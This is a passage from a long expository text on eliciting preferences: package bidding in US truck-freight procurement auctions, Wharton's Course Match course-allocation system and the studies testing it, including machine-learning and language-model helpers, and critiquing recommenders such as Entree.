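Companies also use auctions to buy. The bidders are then suppliers, and the buyer looks for the cheapest acceptable combination of offers. Road freight in the United States looked like an ideal use for package bids. A company with goods to move (a shipper) asks trucking firms (carriers) for a price on each lane, a one-way route such as Atlanta to St Louis. A truck that arrives in St Louis has to go somewhere next, and the carrier earns nothing if it drives there empty. So a carrier may charge less for a lane if it also wins the return lane.

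Sheffi (2004), in *Combinatorial Auctions in the Procurement of Transportation Services*, gives an example with two carriers and these prices per load:

| Lane | Quik | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Nashville to Columbus | $500 | $525 |
| Columbus to Charlotte | $525 | $500 |
| Charlotte to Nashville | $500 | $525 |
| Charlotte to Columbus | $475 | $500 |

If the shipper takes the lowest price on each lane, it pays $1,975 and neither carrier gets a round trip. But Quik also offers the loop from Nashville to Columbus to Charlotte and back to Nashville for $1,325, which is $200 less than its separate prices for those three lanes. With that package and Quik's separate bid on the fourth lane, the shipper pays $1,800.

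Caplice and Sheffi estimate in *Combinatorial Auctions for Truckload Transportation* (2006) that over a hundred companies ran several hundred auctions with software of this kind between 1997 and 2003. Both had helped run dozens of these auctions, and Caplice had written his doctoral thesis on the idea.

### Why truckers rarely bid on packages

Most carriers ignored the new option to bid on packages of lanes. Caplice and colleagues reviewed 14 auctions, interviewed carriers, software vendors and a shipper, and surveyed 57 carriers. According to Palacios-Huerta and colleagues, the study found that shippers received few package bids and rarely accepted them. Caplice and colleagues gave three reasons: good packages took a long time to construct, packages were rarely the cheapest way to cover a set of lanes, and shippers that accepted one often failed to send the carrier the matching loads.

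Bidding took carriers a lot of time. Caplice and Sheffi report that over 80 per cent of carriers in these auctions received at least one request for bids a week, and almost half received at least one a day. Each request took more than a person-week to analyse, even though most carriers submitted only simple prices.

It is less obvious why packages were rarely the cheapest choice. In later data that Caplice presented, which Gilmore (2014), in *MIT's Caplice and the Three Myths of Transportation*, summarises, a package was cheaper than the same carrier's separate bids only 16 per cent of the time. The way carriers set prices may explain part of this. Caplice and Sheffi give a formula that carriers often use for the lowest acceptable price on a lane from i to j:

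price(i, j) = D(i, j) + P(i) − P(j)

D is the direct cost of the trip, and P(i) is what a truck at i can expect to earn on its next load, based on last year's average. Suppose the trip between Atlanta and St Louis costs $450 each way, and P is $150 in Atlanta and $50 in St Louis. The carrier asks at least $550 to go to St Louis and $350 to come back. The total is $900, the direct cost of the two trips, because the P terms cancel around any loop. The separate prices already reflect the average chance of a load home, so a package can improve on them only by making that load more certain.

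Freight contracts fix the price of a load but rarely guarantee how many loads there will be. Caplice (2007), in *Electronic Markets for Truckload Transportation*, notes that a carrier can win a lane and receive no loads on it all year. Quik could win the loop above and find no load waiting in Columbus. Carriers also turn down loads, and in one set of 400,000 shipments their acceptance rates averaged 74 per cent. After the auction, most shippers copied only the individual lane prices into their dispatch systems and left out the conditions that carriers had used to express their preferences.

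Sheffi doubts that carriers found packages too difficult. In his experience, leading carriers understood the method well, and he suspects that they didn't trust shippers to follow through. Two years later, he and Caplice also blamed a lack of good tools, since some early packages linked a dozen lanes with only one or two loads a week on each. Carriers may also have had a strategic reason to keep quiet about their preferences. In *The total package*, a Canadian trucking executive told Huff that shippers already knew which lanes carriers wanted and were offering these "cherries" only to carriers that also took the "pits".

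Public services provide a rough test of the trust explanation, because a winning bus company usually knows which route it will run and for how long. London bus contracts lasted five years, and most bidders in the larger auctions offered at least one package, at a discount of 5 to 8 per cent. In some Swedish bus auctions, package bids won between 30 and 85 per cent of the contracts. However, only five of the 103 firms that bid to clear snow from Danish roads used packages. Most of those 103 firms bid on three contracts or fewer, so they may not have wanted a larger area at any price.

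The retailer Sears bought three-year trucking contracts in auctions with several rounds, some of which attracted more than 2,000 package bids. Ledyard, Olson and colleagues (2002), in *The First Use of a Combined-Value Auction for Transportation Services*, report that Sears saved 13 per cent in 1993 compared with its past practice.

### Discounts and limits instead of packages

Tuomas Sandholm founded CombineNet in 2000 to run auctions for large industrial buyers. He reports in *Expressiveness in Mechanisms and its Relation to Efficiency* that the company had run more than 500. He concludes that traditional package bidding is too limited a bidding language to be usable in practice. CombineNet's software allowed package bids, but suppliers rarely used them and relied instead on volume discounts, capacity limits, conditional offers and alternative products.

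When the food company Mars, using software from IBM, allowed package bids, they typically made up less than 5 per cent of all bids, according to Palacios-Huerta and colleagues. When it allowed other ways of expressing an offer, such as discount schedules, more than 80 per cent of bids used them.

To see how much a compact offer can convey, suppose a manufacturer has 12 plants, each of which needs 200,000 cardboard boxes. There are 4,095 sets of plants that a supplier could serve. Instead of pricing each set, the supplier states:

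- a price of 10 cents a box at every plant
- a 5 per cent discount if it wins at least a million boxes
- a limit of 1.6 million boxes in total

The software can now calculate that six plants would cost $114,000. It can also price all 3,796 sets of up to eight plants and exclude the other 299, which the supplier cannot serve. If the supplier wants a different price at each plant, it needs to state 15 numbers instead of four. Sets the supplier never considered still have prices, whereas a spectrum auction would have treated them as missing bids.

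The same approach can express a carrier's need to balance the number of vehicles on different legs. Palacios-Huerta and colleagues give the example of a carrier that offers up to ten vehicles on one leg and up to twenty on another at $5,000 each, with at most fifteen in total, provided that the number on the first leg is within 50 per cent of the number on the second. This one offer covers 36 combinations of vehicles, so the carrier doesn't have to guess which one the shipper will want.

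These offers work because most suppliers' costs follow a simple pattern, much as Boutilier and colleagues assumed that a buyer's utility for a house was a sum of small pieces. A supplier with an unusual cost, such as a night shift needed only if it serves two particular plants, has to add a condition to its offer. The offers also aren't the suppliers' true costs, because winners are paid what they bid and every supplier therefore has a reason to add a margin.

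Suppliers could even choose what to offer. When Procter & Gamble bought displays for shops, some firms offered only cardboard, printing or installation, while others offered finished displays. The software compared every combination of these offers, so the company didn't have to decide beforehand whether to buy a display whole or in parts.

### Finding out what the buyer wants

Buyers also have preferences to express, since few want only the lowest bill. They care about late deliveries, reliance on a single supplier and the trouble of replacing firms they know. A buyer can include these concerns by putting a price on them before choosing the winners. In another of Sheffi's examples, carrier A bids $500 and is on time for 98 per cent of loads, while carrier B bids $475 and is on time for 95 per cent. If the shipper values each percentage point at $10, the software treats A's bid as $470 and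 picks A, which still receives $500.

The $10 is hard to agree on because the utility function belongs to a whole company, whose departments may disagree or change their minds. Yet many shippers told Sheffi that being forced to agree on such trade-offs was the most valuable part of the auction.

Older methods considered price separately from quality. In 1994 the computer company MicroAge rated 47 carriers on 18 attributes, with weights from 2 for safety ratings to 8 for punctuality. Only the top eight could compete on price, so a carrier in ninth place could not make up for its lower score with a cheaper offer.

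With scenario navigation, the buyer can explore these trade-offs after the bids have arrived. The buyer adds or changes a constraint, the software finds the cheapest allocation that satisfies it, and the buyer looks at the new cost and revises. If the shipper in the four-lane example wants at least two carriers, the cost of the cheapest allocation rises from $1,800 to $1,825. The shipper only needs to decide whether a second carrier is worth $25, not exactly how much it is worth. Critiquing recommenders, which let users react to an item they are shown, also rely on the fact that judging an example is often easier than stating a number.

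Sheffi describes a large car-parts supplier that, in 1998, calculated its annual freight bill under a series of limits on the number of carriers. The bill stopped falling at about 25 carriers. If each extra carrier cost $1 million a year to manage, 15 to 20 would have been best, but most shippers claimed that the cost was much smaller.

Caplice and Sheffi report that shippers, the buyers in freight auctions, commonly ran several dozen scenarios, each with hundreds of constraints. In the auctions they managed between 1997 and 2001, the cheapest allocations would have cut freight costs by 13 per cent on average, but shippers chose allocations that cut them by only 6 per cent, giving up the rest of the savings for the sake of service and other business goals.

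The companies' choices are unusually good evidence of their preferences, because they were choosing among real offers with their own money. But a constraint may not reflect what the company as a whole wants. Some traffic managers added constraints that forced the software to give every existing carrier its old lanes back, which let them obey an order to hold an auction without changing anything.

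### Letting the software choose the questions

In scenario navigation, the buyer has to think of the right constraint to try. In 2004 Boutilier, Sandholm and Shields proposed using minimax regret to elicit a buyer's non-price preferences. Suppose the shipper knows only that a second carrier is worth between $0 and $100. Using Quik alone could leave it up to $75 worse off than the best choice, while using two carriers could leave it at most $25 worse off, so using two is the minimax-regret choice. A program could then ask whether the second carrier is worth more than $25, and either answer would determine which option is better.

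The shipper comparing scenarios faces the same question in this small case. With hundreds of possible constraints, however, the shipper may spend weeks testing rules that barely affect the result and never test one that matters. A regret-based program can look for the uncertainty that could lead to the buyer's largest loss and report how far the current allocation might be from the best one.

An advantage of scenario navigation is that the buyer can add concerns that nobody listed at the start. For example, a manager who sees that an allocation leaves a factory dependent on one small haulier can immediately add a rule to prevent it.

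There is little evidence that buyers used the regret method in live auctions. *Changing the Game in Strategic Sourcing at Procter & Gamble* (Sandholm, Levine and colleagues, 2006) cites the 2004 proposal, and SupplyChainBrain lists a patent called "Preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions" among those CombineNet received in 2010, but neither shows that a buyer answered the method's questions. Sandholm describes CombineNet's customers learning about their trade-offs through what-if analysis.

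### How much the auctions saved

Sandholm, who founded CombineNet, reports that it handled over $40 billion of purchases, with savings of over $5 billion. The size of a saving depends on the baseline. For the first $35 billion, which involved more than 12,000 bidders, Palacios-Huerta and colleagues give a reported saving of 11.1 per cent "year-on-year", presumably compared with what the buyers had paid a year earlier. Procter & Gamble's figure of $294.8 million, or 9.6 per cent, over two and a half years is for "recommended" savings, which may differ from what it actually saved.

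Last year's price is a poor baseline when the market is moving. Caplice (2021) reports in *Reducing uncertainty in freight transportation procurement* that average trucking costs were 10 per cent lower in the spring of 2020 than a year before, and more than 20 per cent higher by the autumn, so the same auction could have appeared to save money in April and raise costs in October. Even in a steady market, a comparison with last year doesn't separate the benefit of richer bids from that of ordinary competition. Sheffi puts typical savings in freight at 3 to 15 per cent, but says it is difficult to tell how much of this any auction would have achieved.

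Freight buying has changed less than auction designers hoped. Caplice reported in 2021 that most large shippers still collected a price for each lane once a year, in a process that took a median of 16 weeks. Optimisation software remains standard, but by 2018 carriers were more likely to set a minimum quantity than to bid on a package of lanes.

Jaggaer, a procurement software company, now owns CombineNet's technology. Keelvar, another vendor, promotes package bids and conditional discounts alongside AI agents. According to the description of The Freight Pod's *Alan Holland, Founder & CEO, Keelvar*, such bids help small fleets win the lanes that suit them. Agents could make packages much quicker to build, but a carrier will still have little reason to discount a round trip if the shipper doesn't promise the return load.

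## Course allocation at Wharton: students reporting values for their schedules

Business schools have to allocate seats in their courses, but they can't sell them because that would be unfair to poorer students. The Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania has about 1,700 MBA students and offers up to 350 courses a semester, and its popular courses have too few seats. A student's interest in one course often depends on which others they get, but no student can rank every possible schedule. A school like Wharton might have hundreds of millions of feasible schedules in a semester, according to *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?* (Budish and Kessler, 2016).

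### Bidding with points

Until 2013, Wharton allocated courses through an auction with artificial money. Each student divided a budget of points into bids on courses. If a course had k seats, the k highest bidders won them, and each paid the highest losing bid. Students could then buy and sell seats in eight further rounds.

Points are worthless outside the auction. A student who saves them for one course and loses by a single point may graduate with points they can't spend, whereas a losing bidder for a painting keeps their money. Sensible bids therefore depend on guesses about what other students will bid. If Negotiation usually sells for 500 points, a student should bid a little over 500 for it, however much they want it, and use the rest elsewhere. As a result, the school can't infer the student's preferences from their bids. According to the trade site MetroMBA, students also bought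 seats in core courses early and resold them as prices rose, and a few accumulated very large numbers of points.

### How Course Match works

Eric Budish, an economist, published an alternative in 2011 called approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, or A-CEEI. Budish, Cachon and colleagues (2017), in *Course Match*, describe the version that Wharton introduced in autumn 2013. Students no longer bid. They report how much they value the courses, and a program shops for them:

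1. The program gives every student a budget of artificial money. Second-year students get 5,000 points plus a random extra of at most about 80, and first-years get less.
2. It searches for a price for each course such that demand roughly matches the number of seats.
3. It gives each student the schedule they value most, according to their report, among those they can afford.

The random extra points break ties. Suppose two students want the last seat in a course above all else, and each has exactly 5,000 points. At a price of 5,000 both buy it, and at 5,001 neither can. If one of them has 5,001 points, only that student can buy the seat at a price of 5,001.

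Prices that fill every course exactly may not exist. Budish proved that with M courses and at most k courses per student, some set of prices keeps the sum of squared errors to at most kM/2, where a course's error is the number of seats by which it is over or under capacity. In spring 2014, with 351 courses and a maximum of eight per student, this limit was 1,404, equivalent to an error of two seats in every course. Because classrooms can't hold extra students, Course Match then raises the prices of overfull courses until everyone fits, and lets students spend up to 10 per cent more on the seats still empty. The main spring run took seven servers 48 hours. In the final allocation, empty seats in courses with a price above zero made up 0.07 per cent of the value of all seats.

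Students have little reason to misreport their values. Their report doesn't affect their budget, and one report among 1,700 hardly moves a price, so a false value mostly risks getting them the wrong schedule. Misreporting can sometimes help, but the helpful misreports that researchers found in small simulated markets would be hard for a student to think of. The weak incentive to misreport removes much of the strategic behaviour that made the spectrum bids hard to interpret. Students may still be unable to describe their preferences accurately.

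### Values for courses and pairs of courses

Students give each course a value from 0 to 100 and can add an adjustment, from −200 to 200, to any pair of courses. The program adds up the values and adjustments to get the value of a schedule, counting a half-credit course at half its value. A course left blank counts as zero, but the program still calculates a value for every combination of the courses the student filled in, whereas an auction has no value for a package that a telecoms company never bid on.

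Suppose a student wants two courses and values Entrepreneurship at 80, Negotiation at 75 and Venture Capital at 70. They think Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital go well together, so they add 20 for that pair. The prices are 3,000, 1,800 and 2,500 points:

| Schedule | Value | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital | 80 + 70 + 20 = 170 | 5,500 |
| Entrepreneurship and Negotiation | 80 + 75 = 155 | 4,800 |
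| Negotiation and Venture Capital | 75 + 70 = 145 | 4,300 |

With 5,000 points, the student gets Entrepreneurship and Negotiation. If they forget the adjustment, the value of the first schedule drops to 150, but they still get the same courses. The mistake matters if the price of Venture Capital falls to 2,000, because they could then afford their favourite pair, but the program would still buy Entrepreneurship and Negotiation.

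These values only have to put complete schedules in the right order. They do not measure what risks a student would take, as answers to a standard gamble do. But because the program adds up the values of individual courses, their sizes matter as well as their order. On the web page for Wharton's *Course Match*, students read that a course valued at 100 is ten times as preferable as one valued at 10, though few people would mean that when they first write down a 10.

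Some preferences are awkward to report this way. A student who wants at most one of four similar finance courses has to enter six negative adjustments, one for each pair. With ten such courses, it would take 45. Others can't be expressed this way at all. Some Wharton students like a balanced schedule, with at least one class every day from Monday to Thursday. Suppose each course meets either on Monday and Wednesday or on Tuesday and Thursday. The student could add 10 points to every pair of courses on different days. But a schedule of five courses split three and two would gain 60 points, while one split four and one would gain 40, even though both are balanced.

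Wharton considered allowing adjustments for three or more courses but decided they would be too complicated. Instead, the program shows students the schedules that rank highest under their reported values, so they can change the values if they disagree with the order.

### Comparing the values with direct choices

Budish and Kessler tested the method before Wharton adopted it. They asked students to choose between pairs of complete schedules and treated those choices as the students' true preferences. They did not assign values to the participants, as in the laboratory spectrum auctions, because the students would then only have copied out numbers instead of reporting their own preferences.

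In late 2011, 132 Wharton MBA students took part in eight sessions, where they saw 25 real courses from the coming semester, each with three to five seats. Each student put together a schedule under both the auction and A-CEEI, and half the sessions began with the auction. For A-CEEI, students had ten minutes to enter their values. They then saw up to 19 pairs of schedules and said which they preferred and how strongly. Some pairs contained the student's own two schedules. Others contained the student's own schedule and either another student's or one they would have received with a budget 10 or 30 per cent larger or smaller.

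In 15.6 per cent of the 1,661 choices, students contradicted their reported values by picking the schedule with the lower total. The rate was 7.9 per cent when the student strongly preferred one schedule. Most contradictions were small. The median gap was 38 points, or about 13 per cent of the rejected schedule's value, and gaps of more than 100 points occurred in only 2.4 per cent of all choices. But three quarters of the students had at least one contradiction.

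Students entered an average of 1.08 adjustments, out of 300 possible pairs, and the median student entered none. Contradictions were no more common in comparisons affected by an adjustment than in others. Many students may have had no strong views about combinations, but their reports clearly left out some preferences. Contradictions were 15 percentage points more likely when the schedule with the lower total was balanced and the other was not, although this estimate is based on only 15 contradictions.

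Students' clearest difficulty was in reporting how much more they valued one course than another. Suppose a student's ten favourite courses are numbered in order, and they compare a schedule of courses 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10 with one of courses 3 to 7. The order alone doesn't settle which is better. If the values fall evenly from 100 to 55, the second schedule is worth more, by 400 to 375. If the top two courses are worth 100 and 95 and the rest fall evenly from 50 to 36, the first is worth more, by 309 to 230. Contradictions were 21 percentage points more common in comparisons like this than in those the order could settle, which implies rates of roughly 32 and 11 per cent. Some of the difference arises because these comparisons tend to be closer, but it was still 15 points after Budish and Kessler allowed for the gap between the two totals.

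### How much the mistakes cost

Since each student had a schedule from both systems, the researchers could count how many preferred each one, first according to the reported values and then according to the direct choices. They did the same for envy, which here means preferring another student's schedule to one's own:

| Number of students | By reported values | By direct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred their A-CEEI schedule | 79 | 56 |
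| Preferred their auction schedule | 35 | 42 |
| Received the same schedule from both | 17 | 17 |
| No clear preference | 1 | 17 |
| Less envy under A-CEEI | 35 | 40 |
| Less envy under the auction | 4 | 23 |

A-CEEI did better on every measure, but its lead over the auction fell from 44 students to 14 when the researchers used direct choices. The 14-student lead is statistically weak (p = 0.094 on a one-sided test, and not significant on a two-sided one). The result for envy is stronger (p = 0.022). More students preferred A-CEEI than the auction in six of the eight sessions, and the other two were ties.

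The fall from 44 to 14 probably exaggerates the harm from mistakes. A-CEEI picks schedules using the reported values, so a course that a student accidentally overrated is more likely to be in their schedule and then counts in A-CEEI's favour. Budish and Kessler therefore treat the first column as an upper limit on what better reporting could achieve.

The direct choices also contain errors. Students whose two schedules differed compared them twice, in the first question and again in the last, with the sides swapped. Of these 115 students, 17 changed their answer. If the reversals came from independent slips, each choice was wrong about 8 per cent of the time, and such slips would explain nearly half of the contradictions. This estimate is rough, because the two schedules may have been unusually close and the students couldn't say they were indifferent. But it suggests that the reported values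 were more accurate than the contradiction rate implies.

Wharton would not let the experiment affect students' real schedules, and offered two prizes of $250 per session, drawn at random. Budish and Kessler argue that careless answers would make the two systems look more alike, and would probably hurt the unfamiliar one more. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't address students who disliked the auction and wanted it to lose. Participants rated the auction about the same as other Wharton students did, so they were at least not unusually hostile to it.

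Budish also had an interest in the result, since he had invented the mechanism. Wharton turned its software into a company, Cognomos, in 2017, six years after the experiment and a year after the first version of the paper, but before its 2020 revision. Budish has a stake in the company and became a director. The mechanism is in the public domain, and Wharton had no right to review the study.

### The first years of use

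The experiment helped persuade Wharton to adopt the system and influenced its details. The school trained students in how to think about the size of their values. It let them see many more of their top-ranked schedules than the ten shown in the laboratory, because a student who likes popular courses may not be able to afford any of the top ten. It also started showing them the prices, after participants complained that they couldn't see why they got the schedule they did.

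Wharton's annual surveys asked students about the auction in its last year and about Course Match in its first:

| Share of students | Auction, 2013 | Course Match, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the system effective or very effective | 24% | 53% |
| Agreed that it allocated classes fairly | 28% | 65% |
| Were satisfied with their schedule | 45% | 64% |

The seats were also more evenly spread. In the last autumn of the auction, 32 per cent of second-year students got none of the 20 most expensive courses, and 5 per cent got three or more. A year later the figures were 13 per cent and zero.

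These changes are large, but they come from comparing one year with the next, and the school introduced training and a new interface at the same time. They also don't show how accurately students reported their values. Budish and Kessler wanted to ask the whole school for its true preferences in the auction's last year, which would have allowed a proper comparison, but the administration feared that this would confuse students who were still bidding strategically.

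*Undergraduate Course Allocation* (2024) notes that several business schools have since replaced bidding with the mechanism. Some ask students for less information than Wharton does. At Columbia, students rank their classes and can set a rule that they want only one, two or three from a group, according to Columbia Business School's *Course Match Overview*. This rule replaces the long list of negative adjustments. Ranking spares students the task they found hardest, but the program still needs numbers to add up, so it derives them from the ranks. When a student's ranking doesn't settle which of two schedules is better, the result depends on the conversion formula.

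Asking students for less information doesn't guarantee that they will answer. *Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms* (2025) describes a survey that asked students at one university only about individual courses, to avoid overloading them. About 30 per cent of the students gave usable responses, 700 in total. Another 109 submitted the form without entering any preferences, although this meant that they weren't paid.

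### Correcting the values with comparisons

If students choose between schedules more reliably than they assign numbers to courses, a program could use a few choices to correct the numbers. Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues propose such a program in *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (2022). Students first fill in the usual form. The software trains a small neural network on each student's values to predict how much the student would like any schedule, and calculates provisional prices. The student then chooses between two schedules they could afford at those prices. The software retrains the network on the answer and selects another pair in less than a second. The final allocation uses the networks' predictions instead of the values on the form. Students can skip these questions.

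Soumalias and colleagues illustrate this with a student who wants two of four courses and can afford any two except 1 and 2 together. For simplicity, the example uses plain course values instead of a neural network:

| | Course 1 | Course 2 | Course 3 | Course 4 | Best affordable pair | True value of that pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 85 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 1 and 3 | 135 |
| Reported values | 75 | 77 | 42 | 45 | 2 and 4 | 110 |
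| After one question | 80 | 72 | 42 | 45 | 1 and 4 | 125 |
| After two questions | 80 | 72 | 47 | 40 | 1 and 3 | 135 |

The first question compares courses 2 and 4 with courses 1 and 4, the two affordable pairs with the highest predicted values. The student prefers 1 and 4, so the software raises its estimate for course 1 and lowers its estimate for course 2. After the second answer, the software also puts courses 3 and 4 in the correct order. The estimates are still wrong, but they now produce the right schedule.

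When there are more schedules to compare, the software keeps a sorted list of those the student has already judged. It asks the student to compare each new schedule with one in the middle of the list, then with one in the middle of the remaining half, and so on until it finds the new schedule's place. Because the list is sorted, one answer can reveal the order of several pairs.

The researchers tested this on simulated students, whose mistakes they adjusted to match the rate and size of the contradictions in the Wharton experiment. Across their settings, ten comparisons per student raised average utility by 7 to 11 per cent and the utility of the worst-off student by 17 to 29 per cent. In the main setting, ordinary Course Match achieved 79.3 per cent of the average utility possible with full knowledge of everyone's preferences. Ten comparisons raised this to 87.6 per cent and twenty to 90.2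 per cent. Ten comparisons picked at random raised it to 79.9 per cent, so nearly all the benefit came from choosing the questions well.

One reason to expect less from real students is that the simulation may overstate how much there was to correct. The participants at Wharton gave values to only about half of the 25 courses, and the simulation treats the rest as courses whose values they forgot to enter. But Budish and Kessler had recommended entering at least 12 values, and the median student entered exactly 12. Many of the blanks may have been courses the students didn't want or didn't expect to need.

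Second, the simulated students in the main tests never make a mistake in a comparison, whereas 17 of the 115 real students reversed their own answer. Soumalias and colleagues report that the gains remain high even with many wrong answers. However, in a later paper, the same group reports that half the benefit is lost when 16 per cent of answers are wrong.

### Letting a language model answer the questions

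*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) aims to spare students the comparisons altogether. After filling in the form, a student writes a description of what they want, for instance that they would like a free day and that two of the courses cover the same material. A language model reads the description and answers about 300 comparisons for the student. Students can also use the description to mention preferences that the form has no box for.

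The model answered 72 to 75 per cent of the comparisons correctly, which is probably far less accurate than the students themselves would be. Its answers still raised the value of the students' schedules by 19 per cent over what the form alone achieved, compared with 14 per cent for twenty error-free answers from the student in the same simulation. The researchers used a training method that tolerates wrong answers. With a standard method, the gain from the model's answers was only 8 per cent. They also had the model list the courses in each schedule and work through the student's preferences before choosing. Without this step, its accuracy fell to 60 per cent and the gain was no longer statistically significant.

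In a separate test with random errors, answers that were 60 per cent accurate still helped slightly, but at 55 per cent accuracy the schedules were 14 per cent worse than with the form alone. A language model's errors may do more harm than random ones, because if it misreads a student's remark about mornings, it will probably get every comparison that depends on mornings wrong in the same direction.

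The students in these tests were simulated too. A language model wrote their descriptions from a full list of their values and of the courses that went well or badly together, with instructions to leave nothing out. A real student might write two sentences and forget the course they care about most. The simulation also gave every course unlimited seats, so students didn't compete for them. But most of the tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. In a brief trial with OpenAI's o1, which the researchers stopped because of the cost, accuracy rose above 80 per cent. With today's models, the quality of the descriptions may well matter more than the model's ability to read them.

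Neither paper reports any use with real students. The first leaves a trial at a school to future work, and suggests asking each student afterwards to compare the schedule they received with the one ordinary Course Match would have given them. The second says careful study would come before any deployment of the language-model version. For the spring 2026 semester, students still had to find their own mistakes. Wharton's *Course Match* page advised them to look through the schedules the program would choose and adjust their values wherever they disagreed.

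## Critiquing recommenders: from restaurant guides to MovieLens

Wharton's students know roughly what a finance course involves before they give it a value, but people looking for a flat or a laptop often don't know what is on offer, and may not realise that a feature matters to them until they see an item that has it. Critiquing lets them search by reacting to examples. The system shows an item, the user says how it should differ, for example cheaper or quieter, and the system shows another, until the user accepts an item or gives up.

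Burke, Hammond and Young described an early family of such systems in *The FindMe Approach to Assisted Browsing* (1997). The best known, Entree, recommended restaurants in Chicago and was open to the public on the web from July 1996. Burke, in *Semantic ratings and heuristic similarity for collaborative filtering*, follows one search:

1. The user names a restaurant they already like, Chinois on Main in Santa Monica.
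2. Entree finds a similar one in Chicago, Yoshi's Cafe, which also combines Asian and French cooking.
3. The user wants a cheaper meal and clicks "Less $$".
4. Entree shows Lulu's, a cheaper and equally creative Asian restaurant. It has lost the French influence, so the user can accept that or critique again.

Each of Entree's buttons changed one feature, such as price or noise, so it was a unit critique. A compound critique changes several features at once, for example "cheaper and lighter, but with a smaller screen". In example critiquing, users can state a preference about any feature of the items they see, in any order, and change it later, instead of depending on ready-made critiques.

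### What the system learns from a critique

Asking for something cheaper reveals little by itself, since nearly everyone would rather pay less. It suggests that the user wants to improve the price first, but doesn't show how much they would give up for it. The system learns more from the item the user moves to. Suppose the user switches from a laptop that costs €1,500 and weighs 2 kg to one that costs €1,200, weighs 2.5 kg and is otherwise the same. Then the extra half kilo bothers them no more than paying another €300 would.

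Many critiquing systems assume that utility is a weighted sum of features. Write V_i for how good an item is on feature i, and w_i for the importance of that feature. A move from item a to item b then implies

Σ w_i · [V_i(b) − V_i(a)] ≥ 0

Each move puts one bound on the weights, much as each clock round in a spectrum auction puts bounds on the values of packages.

Vasudevan and Chakraborti (2014), in *Mining User Trails in Critiquing Based Recommenders*, interpret Entree's logs similarly. In one sample session, a diner asks for something cheaper than restaurant 1, looks at restaurants 3, 10 and 2, and makes the next critique from restaurant 2. They infer that the diner prefers 2 to the others as a cheaper alternative to 1. They could combine such inferences from many sessions to rank restaurants, so that later users would have fewer to look through. But that next critique was also "cheaper",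 so the diner was not satisfied with restaurant 2.

A critique still carries more information than a simple dislike. As Burke points out, someone who dislikes *Die Hard* may find it too violent or not violent enough, and the two complaints call for opposite recommendations. He tested this on 199 long Entree sessions. Each program received a group of restaurants, including six the user had moved away from, and had to pick the one where the user had started or stopped. A program that compared users by the reasons for their moves was right more than 95 per cent of the time when given only four of the user's reactions. Programs that reduced the reactions to likes and dislikes did much worse.

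The system also has to remember earlier critiques. Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2011), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, give an example with seven homes:

| Home | Rent (Swiss francs) | Type | Minutes to university | Furnished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | Room | 17 | Yes |
| 2 | 500 | Room | 32 | Yes |
| 3 | 600 | Apartment | 14 | No |
| 4 | 600 | Studio | 5 | No |
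| 5 | 650 | Apartment | 32 | No |
| 6 | 700 | Studio | 2 | Yes |
| 7 | 800 | Apartment | 7 | No |

A student wants a low rent, no furniture and a journey of less than ten minutes, and home 4 is their best compromise. A system that doesn't store earlier critiques starts with home 1, the cheapest. The student asks for something unfurnished and gets home 3. They ask for something closer and get home 7, which the system rates as more similar to home 3 than the studio is because both are apartments. They say it is too expensive, and the system returns to home 3. This loop can repeat forever without the student seeing home 4. If the system stored the critiques, it would look for a cheap home that is both unfurnished and close, and find home 4 immediately.

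### Compound critiques from the remaining items

Unit critiques can make a search long and can mislead people. A camera buyer may keep asking for lower prices, then find that no camera in that range has the resolution they need and have to go back. Designers of early systems wrote a few compound critiques by hand, such as "sportier" in a car recommender, but these stayed on the screen even when no sporty cars were left.

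In *Dynamic Critiquing*, Reilly, McCarthy and colleagues generate new compound critiques at each step. Suppose the system is showing a PC with a 14-inch monitor and a 40 GB disk for €1,500. It describes each remaining PC by its differences from this one, for example "smaller monitor, larger disk, more expensive". It then searches for differences that often occur together, with a method shops use to find products people buy together. If half the remaining PCs have a smaller monitor and a larger disk, the system can offer that pair as a single critique, and a user who clicks on it eliminates the other half.

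A catalogue of 120 PCs produced more than 200 compound critiques at the start of a search, and the system showed five of them. Two thirds of the critiques involved two or three features, so most were short enough to read. Choosing the five is a compromise, because a critique that fits few of the remaining PCs eliminates more of them but is less likely to match what the user wants.

The method shortened searches by up to 40 per cent in tests with simulated users. Each had a target PC and never chose a critique that would rule it out, whereas real shoppers don't know their target in advance.

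*On the Evaluation of Dynamic Critiquing* (McCarthy, McGinty and colleagues, 2005) compared the main versions in a large trial with real users. *Evaluating Compound Critiquing Recommenders* (Reilly, Zhang and colleagues, 2007) reported that live trials of the method had produced shorter sessions and more satisfied users. It also compared the method with a rival that starts from an estimate of the user's utility function. The rival finds the five products with the highest predicted utility and describes each by how it differs from the product on the screen. When the user picks one, the system takes that product's features as the user's new preferred values and adjusts the weights.

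In September 2006, 83 people used both systems to find a laptop they would be willing to buy. Most favoured the utility-based system, but it also had a more informative screen, which separated what each critique would improve from what it would make worse. In November, the researchers gave both systems this screen and recruited 85 people, who searched for a laptop with one system and a camera with the other. Afterwards, participants looked through the whole catalogue and said whether they would keep their choice:

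| | Common differences | Highest predicted utility |
|---|---|---|
| Laptops (403): products viewed | 6.6 to 7.0 | 9.2 to 10.1 |
| Laptops: kept their choice | 64.6% | 68.4% |
| Cameras (103): products viewed | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| Cameras: kept their choice | 57.9% | 82.5% |

For cameras, the utility-based system was clearly better on both measures. For laptops, it took longer, and its small lead in accuracy was not statistically significant. The screen design affected the results about as much as the method did. The older system needed 8.9 steps for laptops with its original one-line critiques, and with the new screen users no longer clearly preferred one system.

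Even in the best case, about one user in six found a camera they liked better once they saw the full list. The trial couldn't measure abandonment because participants were told to choose something, whereas a real shopper who had seen eight unsuitable laptops could have left.

### Examples that bring out preferences

Pearl Pu, Boi Faltings and their colleagues in Lausanne preferred example critiquing, partly because direct questions can produce misleading answers. Suppose a system asks the student whether they want a room, a studio or an apartment. The student has no preference, but knows that apartments are usually unfurnished and so answers "apartment". The system treats this as a real preference and recommends home 3 or home 7 instead of home 4.

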